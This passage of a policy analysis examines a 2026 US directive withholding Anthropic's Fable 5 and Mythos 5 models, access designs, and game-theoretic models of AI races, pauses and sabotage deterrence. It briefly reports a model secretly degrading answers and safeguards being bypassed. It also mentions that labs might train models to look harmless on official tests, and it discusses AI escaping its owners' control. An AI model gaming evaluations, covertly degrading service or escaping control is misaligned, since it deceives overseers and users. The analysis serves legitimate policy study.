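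Nobody has published a count of flaws that stayed open because of the shutdown, or identified an attack that Mythos 5 would have prevented. Defenders still had Anthropic's older models and a long backlog of flaws to repair, so two weeks without the newest model probably did little damage. A year-long ban would be more serious, particularly for foreign programmers who maintain software that American networks use.

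In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, who worked on military cyber policy at the Defense Department, argues that the administration abandoned its strategy of having American companies and agencies fix as many flaws as possible before rivals had similar models. He writes that it did so after learning that unauthorised people had used restricted models and that users could sometimes get around the safeguards of public ones.

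Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some criminals get them too. He compares this to open-source software and to programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, both of which reveal weaknesses but make software safer overall. The comparison is weaker for a model that can also write the attack. A person who reports a flaw usually gives the developer time to repair it, whereas a criminal with such a model can find a flaw and exploit it the same day.

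Ferren's proposal for public money is more convincing. Anthropic and other companies have paid for some of the defenders' access, and he doubts that they will keep doing so on a large scale once they answer to public shareholders. He wants the government to fill the gap and pay for tests of open-source projects and industrial control systems that now get little attention. Such spending would help defenders whether or not the government also restricted access.

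### Foreign revenue

Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), which cites the company's IPO filing. The table applies that share to later revenue figures from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The 2026 results are estimates because the foreign share may have changed.

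| Period | Total revenue ($ billion) | Foreign revenue, if one-third ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 33.2 | 11.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 5.7 |
| A full year at the October 2026 pace | 80 | 27 |

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its revenue from foreign customers equaled about 57 percent of that. Permanently losing those customers would make it much harder to pay for the next model, and Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under its purchase commitments and leases in the 12 months after September.

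These figures overstate the loss while chips are scarce. If Anthropic stopped serving a bank in Frankfurt, it could sell that computing capacity to an American company that had been waiting for it, or use it for research. The loss would grow if new data centres opened and American demand could not use all their capacity.

The revenue share understates how many foreigners would lose access. Nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States in September 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025), but consumers bring in relatively little money, since subscriptions made up less than 20 percent of revenue that year. The geographic split of revenue is uncertain because about 47 percent of sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, whose customers may be anywhere.

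The June shutdown had no visible effect on Anthropic's sales. All 18 days fell in the second quarter, when the company's revenue was $11.6 billion. Losing all revenue on those days would have cost it about $2.3 billion, but the directive covered only two models, which had been on the market for three days. Before the ban, the Wall Street Journal had reported a projection of $10.9 billion for the quarter, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic beat that projection by 6 percent, though it might have earned still more with Fable 5 on sale.

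Growth then slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blames disappointing Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI and customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable. These explanations have little to do with the ban.

Investors had reason to be concerned about Anthropic's share sale. Semafor observed during the shutdown that it is hard to sell shares at a value of nearly $1 trillion when one of the main products is off the market. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how much the ban had hurt Anthropic's prospects, and did so again after the government lifted it. Its pessimistic forecast for the company's value 90 days later rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its central forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch thus saw the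 ban mainly as making a very bad outcome worse. These figures are only forecasts, and Anthropic still filed publicly for its listing in October.

In the filing, Anthropic warns of a continuing risk that new American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China, add compliance work and shrink its market, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects large losses.

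### Foreign researchers

Until the 26 June exemption, the directive could have kept some of the people who built and tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from using them.

Other American laboratories would have the same problem. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. A ban on foreign persons would not affect all of these researchers, because export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons. But permanent residence can take many years to get, so the ban would shut out the newest arrivals.

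A government can exempt a laboratory's employees fairly easily, as the Commerce Department did. Universities would be harder to exempt because they have many foreign students and few export-control lawyers. A professor might have to get licences for half a research group or stop the whole group from using the model.

Academics already complain about their limited access to frontier models. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns of a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may do advanced research. He wants a shared, well-funded research centre instead. He is mainly criticising companies, but a nationality ban would add a second permission that foreign researchers need. There is no evidence yet that researchers have left the United States because of the directive.

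### New customers for rivals

The risk-analysis company RANE warned in June that American limits on releases and exports could help Chinese competitors win foreign markets. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that use of Chinese open-weight models surged on OpenRouter around that time, and that several reached the top of its usage rankings, but it connects the surge to customers who wanted to spend less on AI. American companies such as Airbnb had chosen Chinese models for the same reason, although no restriction pushed them to.

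RUSI mentions other countries that build on Chinese models, such as Singapore, whose national programme uses Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore made that choice in 2025, so the June directive cannot have caused it either. Hurel predicts that more developing countries will do the same if American models look unreliable.

Whether a Chinese company gains depends on what else customers can buy. When only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable, customers could switch to older versions of Claude or to models from OpenAI and Google. A ban on every American frontier model would leave most foreign customers with Chinese models, weaker European and Canadian ones, or American open-weight models. The cost would therefore grow faster than the number of restricted models.

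### The split among supporters of American leadership

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected publicly after the White House asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. A year earlier, Trump had called for the United States to win the AI race by supporting innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," Sacks wrote. He accepts that there is a race and concludes that the government should not interfere.

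Sacks's side fears a rule that slows only American companies. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that laboratories have improved quickly because they constantly leapfrog one another. A 30-day delay would use up half of a two-month lead in the models available to customers, or an eighth of an eight-month lead. But a laboratory can use an unreleased model for its own research during the delay, so its next model need not be late.

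Writing for the American Enterprise Institute in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Mark Jamison (2026) argues for spreading American technology as widely as possible. He points out that American operating systems and cloud services became global standards because people everywhere could use them. Foreigners who cannot buy American AI will buy from other suppliers, and many will stay with them after the restriction ends.

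The weakest part of Jamison's argument is its reliance on network effects and user data, which have not protected any leader in the AI market so far. China's draft rules from October would also leave most of its models easy for foreigners to obtain, whereas Jamison expected China to keep its best models to itself and leave foreign customers to the United States. If Chinese models remain easy to obtain, an American ban on supplying allied customers would harm the United States more than he expected.

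Others who want the United States to lead accept slower releases for the sake of security. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios that government involvement is "super important" as long as it balances safety with broad access. OpenAI went along with the delay of GPT-5.6 but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Investors complained more about unclear rules than about regulation itself. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but says it is hard to build a product when the rules keep changing.

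Jamison and Ferren object much less to restrictions on China than to restrictions on other countries. Jamison accepts restrictions on hostile governments and on abilities with clear military uses. Ferren supports measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models and wants tighter controls on chips. Neither sees a good reason to deny Canadians access to American models.

### How the design changes the cost

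A government can withhold a model in at least four ways, and they differ greatly in who loses access. The table compares them.

| Design | Who loses access | Revenue at risk | Effect on defenders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all foreign persons | Everyone abroad and many foreigners at home | About a third of Anthropic's total | Foreign defenders lose the model, and Americans may too | It treats allies like rivals |
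| Ban on named rival states | People and companies from those states | Little, because Anthropic already refuses to sell in China | Small | Rivals can use false identities |
| Staged access for vetted users | Everyone else, for weeks or months | Sales come later | Vetted defenders get a head start | Somebody has to choose whom to trust |
| Limits on particular functions | Nobody, but the model refuses some requests | Little | The model may refuse legitimate security work | Users resent errors and hidden limits |

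In June, a ban on all foreign persons became a ban on everyone. To prevent that, an AI company would have to make Americans prove their citizenship or residence before they could use a chatbot. Checking a business customer's location and owners is easier, because the customer already has to give its address and payment details.

Enforcing a ban on named states still means losing some revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or $1.7 to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. That includes violations of every kind, so customers from rival states presumably account for only part of it.

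The cost of staged access depends on how competitors catch up. Suppose a developer can charge a premium for six months before cheaper models match its own. If competitors would catch up on the same date regardless of what the developer did, a one-month delay costs it a sixth of the income from that premium. If they catch up by distilling the model's answers, they cannot start until the developer releases it, so the developer can still charge the premium for close to six months.

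Limits on a model's functions do the least harm to allies, but only if users can see them. Anthropic apologised on 11 June, the day before the directive, because Fable 5 had been secretly giving worse answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model. Ferren argues that allies will not rely on a model if its developer can secretly make it worse. Critics also complained that Fable 5 sent questions about cybersecurity to a weaker model, which made it less useful to the defenders who needed it most.

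When malicious requests are rare, it is hard to block them without also blocking many harmless ones. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 99 percent of malicious requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 990 malicious ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95 percent of the blocked requests would be harmless. Developers can partly solve this problem by loosening the filter for users they have vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

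### Who decides on access?

Hurel thinks the tiers in staged access matter less than who sets them, what published criteria they use, and how someone denied access can appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI each vet security researchers under their own system, and the American government sets its threshold for review in secret. She contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which states in published law when officials may demand information about a model or test it.

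Hurel worries most that the government could shape what a company sells, which she calls capture. A laboratory that negotiates alone, with no common standard to point to, has little power to refuse. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the armed forces could use its models. Laboratories also have a commercial reason to agree, because the government is a valuable customer and may favour companies that cooperate. RUSI proposes published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner. Hurel also asks whether the government needs 30 days with an unreleased model, and whether anyone can end that access once the review is over.

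In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) worries about capture by companies too. He recounts that Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Lutnick sent his letter within about 24 hours. The public does not know whether anyone independent checked the finding first. The government acted on information from a company with conflicting interests, since Amazon sells access to Claude but also develops competing models.

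Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with these features:

- emergency powers written for AI, with remedies in proportion to the problem;
- safeguards against control by companies or politicians;
- enough money and staff to do its own tests;
- a path towards mutual recognition, so that allies accept one another's reviews.

In June, such an agency could have tested the Amazon technique itself and ordered Anthropic to fix the filter, while vetted defenders kept access to Mythos 5. Some people suspected that the directive was revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Rasser's argument does not depend on that suspicion, but such suspicions would be easier to test if an agency had to give reasons for its decisions.

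One objection is that industry or the president could capture the agency too. Rasser replies that the current system already lets companies' unchecked claims determine what the public may use. That is a good reason to want a formal process, but it does not show that Congress could design one that stays independent. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warns in Axios that laboratories might train their models to look harmless on the official tests.

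Mutual recognition would do the most to reduce the burden on allies. If the British government had tested a model and vetted its own hospitals and banks, the United States could accept them as users without checking each one. But the United States would have to trust Britain to keep the model from excluded countries, and Britain would want a say in which countries were excluded.

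## If AI were winner-take-all, would withholding models be the right response?

Even if the first country to build superintelligence would win nearly everything, withholding models would not clearly be the right response. A larger prize gives the rival more reason to race, and a rival that expects to lose permanently has reason to steal the leader's system or attack its project. Withholding makes most sense if the leader would use the extra time to make its AI safe and the rival could do little in response.

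### When racing pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the race between two countries to one choice. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or speeds up by spending less on safety. One of them gets AGI first. The model has four quantities:

- A, what the first country gains;
- B, what the second country gains from using AGI once the other has built it;
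- x, the chance that a country at the normal pace still comes first when its rival speeds up, which is below one half;
- c, the harm to both countries from accidents, misuse or war if either speeds up.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent. If neither country speeds up, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If only one speeds up, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − c = 8 − c, and the other expects 4 − c. If both speed up, each expects 6 − c. The table shows one country's payoff for two levels of harm.

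| | c = 1, rival keeps normal pace | c = 1, rival speeds up | c = 3, rival keeps normal pace | c = 3, rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country keeps normal pace | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Country speeds up | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When the harm is 1, each country does better by speeding up whatever its rival does, so both speed up and get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 3, each country does best by copying its rival, which makes this a coordination game. Neither country gains by changing course alone, whether both are holding back or both are speeding up.

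In the RAND model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever (0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c. The left side is 2 in the example, but it would be 2.5 if the loser got nothing and 0.5 if the loser got 8. A winner-take-all prize therefore makes restraint harder, because the shared danger has to be greater before either country would hold back.

The model counts the harm only once, even if both countries race, so the second country to race adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. In the example, a country would hold back even against a racing rival if its own racing added more than 2 to the harm.

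A second version of the model has many rounds of investment, and AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p. Countries also earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Mutual restraint is stable if it earns each country more per round than speeding up alone would, by at least this margin:

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c]

With a harm of 1, the margin is 0.11 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and 1 if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. The condition is also hard to meet when AGI is far off, because a company that develops faster will often have better products to sell. Countries can do better if each threatens to race forever once the other cheats, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

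*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a more pessimistic RAND model. In it, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single-round game they sabotage each other. Repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

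### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The race is winner-take-all when W is 1, and the loser does as well as the winner when W is 0. Both countries lose C if the winner loses control of its superintelligence, and a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of doing so.

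The table applies their formulas to four cases with fairly little uncertainty about the technology. It shows how large C must be before each country would pause, given that the other does.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same policy (%) | Leader pauses if C is at least | Follower pauses if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
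| 1 | 90 | Any value | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 90 | Any value | 2.3 |

In an evenly matched, winner-take-all race, both countries would be willing to pause if they thought a catastrophe was at least 1.6 times as bad as victory was good. Many people would rate human extinction as far worse than that. But a country would pause while its rival raced only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 8.9 times as bad as victory was good, so each would still need confidence that the other would pause too.

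A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, because a follower with little chance of winning safely has more reason to gamble. If W is 1, C is 2 and the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, the leader pauses and the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It is a problem for anyone who wants a longer lead so that the leader can slow down.

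The model is probably too favourable to a moratorium. It represents a "pause" as slow, perfectly safe development in which one country still eventually wins. The leading country would find a true ban less attractive, because it would have to give up its likely victory. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly Western open letters, American polls and new safety institutes, which reveal little about what Chinese leaders think. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

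### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent for good would see the leader's project as a threat to its survival. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. If its spies could steal the research instead, it could keep pace and the leader would gain little. Tighter security around the research would therefore give the rival more reason to attack.

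Katzke and Futerman see three ways out of this dilemma for the United States, none of them good. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might try to hide the project, but its enormous data centres would make that hard. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

Winning could be dangerous too. AI that improved fast enough to give a decisive advantage would also be harder to control, and if it could defeat any army, it could defeat its owner's. If the developers did keep control, the company or officials in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their own country.

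The weakest step in the argument is the attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would go to war over research that looks harmless, especially against a nuclear-armed rival. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. The objection about politicians does not rebut Katzke and Futerman, who assume that governments understand the technology. The other objections do, because a government can understand a threat and still have no good way to stop it.

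Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", a coordination game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These last two payoffs follow their description of the game, because their printed table appears to swap them.) A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. In the RAND example with a harm of 3, that threshold rises to 67 percent. How good verification has to be therefore depends heavily on payoffs that nobody has measured.

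Their argument also assumes that defeat by a rival is no better than destruction by AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) criticises this simplification in its own model of the race. States would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines, which makes the risk of losing easier to accept and racing more tempting, particularly if a catastrophe is unlikely.

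### Threatened sabotage or resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to stop a rival's bid for dominance, by force if necessary. They propose a system of deterrence based on that expectation, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that sought a monopoly on superintelligence would face sabotage of its training runs, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on its data centres. They expect this threat to deter any state from trying.

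They would still withhold dangerous AI and advanced chips from terrorists, and they want their own country to stay competitive. But they see an attempt to leave the other great power helplessly behind as a cause of conflict.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives several reasons to doubt that MAIM would work. Neither rival could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to strike, because AI improves in many small steps and spying on its progress is unreliable. Two governments watching each other for the first sign of danger could easily start a war by mistake. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side had to strike first because each could still retaliate after an attack.

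Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to MAIM because it would slow both sides down, but they doubt sabotage will stay feasible. Large, state-backed projects may be hard to hack, and AI could make surveillance good enough to catch saboteurs.

RAND's Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, takes nearly the opposite approach, relying on resilience and on defences against a rival's AI weapons. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep the country's options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

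In terms of the RAND game, resilience raises B, because a country that can protect itself loses less by coming second. If both countries were resilient, both would have less reason to race. Mazarr proposes a similar strategy in which each country would also formally promise not to attack the other's AI programme.

Resilience and MAIM conflict because MAIM relies on rivals being able to sabotage each other's data centres, and a resilient data centre can survive an attack. Which is better depends on whether AI is winner-take-all. If AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, resilience looks much safer. If a breakthrough would overwhelm every defence, a country could not withstand it, and protecting its own data centres would mainly convince its rival to strike early.

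### The case for seeking a lead anyway

Supporters of a lead mainly reply that agreements are hard to verify, that a lead allows more time for safety, and that an authoritarian winner would be worse than a democratic one.

Verification is a serious obstacle. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn military secrets. Abiri adds in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the rivalry itself creates the mistrust that blocks credible verification. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to police than AI in general, because it would need huge, recognisable data centres. This argument was more convincing in 2024. Companies now use the same kind of hardware to serve customers and to run thousands of research agents, so inspectors can't tell what a data centre is for from its size.

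The length of a pause is also a problem. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would have the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres throughout. Even if monitoring costs half as much as expected, Gan's model supports a pause only about half as long as Plan A's five years. If monitoring costs twice as much as expected, the model supports no agreement.

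The second reply assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety. It may not, and a follower that is far behind may take more risks to catch up, as in the "subversion" case. The reply is strongest if the follower is too far behind to catch up even by cutting corners, which a leader two to eight months ahead can't assume.

The RAND game partly supports the third reply. Suppose a government thinks a rival's victory would be terrible, so that B is −6 instead of 2. The threshold of harm for restraint then rises from 2 to 4. But the Chinese government may fear an American victory just as much, which would make China harder to restrain.

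Katzke and Futerman answer that a race could destroy American democracy as well, because a few people would develop the winning system in secret and then control it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark goes further, predicting that if the two countries race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". Which government comes first matters little if that outcome is likely, but a great deal if the winner would probably keep control, so the third reply depends on how hard advanced AI is to control.

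### Withholding without racing

Withholding models and racing to build better ones are separate choices. Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights while trying to catch up with American laboratories, and a leading country could keep its best model at home and spend the next six months on safety. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish keeping a general technological advantage from racing to superintelligence. Their argument counts heavily against a secret crash programme, but much less against refusing to sell Claude in Beijing.

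Withholding can still push a rival towards racing. In the RAND model, B is what the loser gains from using the winner's AGI. If China expects the United States to keep AGI to itself, B falls towards zero. Restraint can hold only if the shared harm exceeds a threshold, which rises from 2 to 2.5 as B falls from 2 to 0. If the shared harm is 2.2, restraint can therefore hold when B is 2, but both countries race when B is 0.

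Refusing to sell China one of today's models mainly affects what Chinese leaders expect the United States to do later, and barely changes what AGI will be worth to China. How US officials justify a restriction therefore matters as much as its terms. An official who calls it a way to lock in permanent superiority gives China more reason to race than one who calls it a temporary measure against hackers.

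### Does withholding reassure or alarm a rival?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government with aggressive plans could easily make the same promises, so a convincing signal has to involve a sacrifice that such a government would not want to make.

Two problems make such signals unusually difficult with AI. The gains from world domination could be so large that an aggressive government would accept almost any loss, wait until it had the advantage and then break its promise. Intentions can also change, because a new president may want different things and even the same president may become more ambitious once domination is possible.

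By this standard, a ban on Chinese users reassures nobody, because the United States gives up little by imposing it and an aggressive government would impose it too. Withholding a model from everyone, including American customers and the US armed forces, is a much greater sacrifice and is easier to explain as caution. Even then, Chinese officials could suspect that the US armed forces were using it in secret.

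They may also see little difference between a company's decision and the government's. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The Chinese researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Even a modest reassuring signal could be enough to prevent a desperate response if China doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would last. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of decisive defeat. Withholding today's models is therefore very unlikely to provoke an attack. Nobody appears to have published evidence on whether withholding them has made Chinese laboratories or officials hurry.

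A public warning about a dangerous model can make a rival hurry, even if the warning is sincere. Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can warn defenders about a dangerous ability. A competitor may infer from the warning that the laboratory has made progress, and make its next investment sooner. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report more dangers produces more warnings, but makes each one more likely to speed up the competitor.

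Adding a confidential channel for a narrower group can greatly reduce that reaction. This is a reason to tell software maintainers privately about a danger before announcing that a model is too powerful to sell. But such secrecy conflicts with the aim of reassuring rivals, who may become more suspicious if they discover it.

### Would sharing lower the stakes?

If a smaller prize makes countries less eager to race, a leader could try to shrink the prize by sharing what it wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies the size of the prize for companies. In the paper, three laboratories compete after AI can automate machine-learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. One of them wins a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

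A laboratory that speeds up gets all the benefit of its better chance of winning the prize but counts only a third of the danger it adds. The table shows how the laboratory's behaviour changes with the size of the prize.

| Prize as a share of the industry's final value (%) | Compute spent on making models more capable (%) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 49 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
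| 75 | 95 | 81 |
| Any size, with one rule for all laboratories | 0.06 | 6 |

With the middle prize, the laboratories take 18 months to get through the period, compared with the 69 months they would take if one rule set the pace for all of them to maximise their joint value.

The direction of these results is more informative than the numbers. Gan took the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's judgement and adjusted the model so that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

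The laboratories in the model race even though it contains no foreign rival, so a longer American lead over China would not by itself make American companies slow down. Restraint by one company would not achieve much either. If one laboratory adopted the slow pace alone, its rivals would cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent.

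Safety audits do not remove the incentive to race. Six AI and chip companies agreed to such audits on 29 September 2026 in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not limit how fast they can develop AI. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is still 54 percent after every laboratory raises the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, partly because the laboratories race harder.

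If every laboratory published each finding immediately, none could get ahead, so the race would end and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real laboratories publish late and keep some work private. Gan also leaves out foreign countries and does not model misuse, the main reason to keep the most dangerous models from the public.

A leader could share the gains from AI without sharing everything it knows, for example by guaranteeing a rival hosted access to systems for medicine and industry. In Roussel and colleagues' model, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves how severe a catastrophe must be for evenly matched countries to pause. But the rival would have to believe the guarantee, and the leader can cut off hosted access overnight, as the United States did in June. Publishing the weights would be a more credible way to share, but the rival could also use them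 for weapons.
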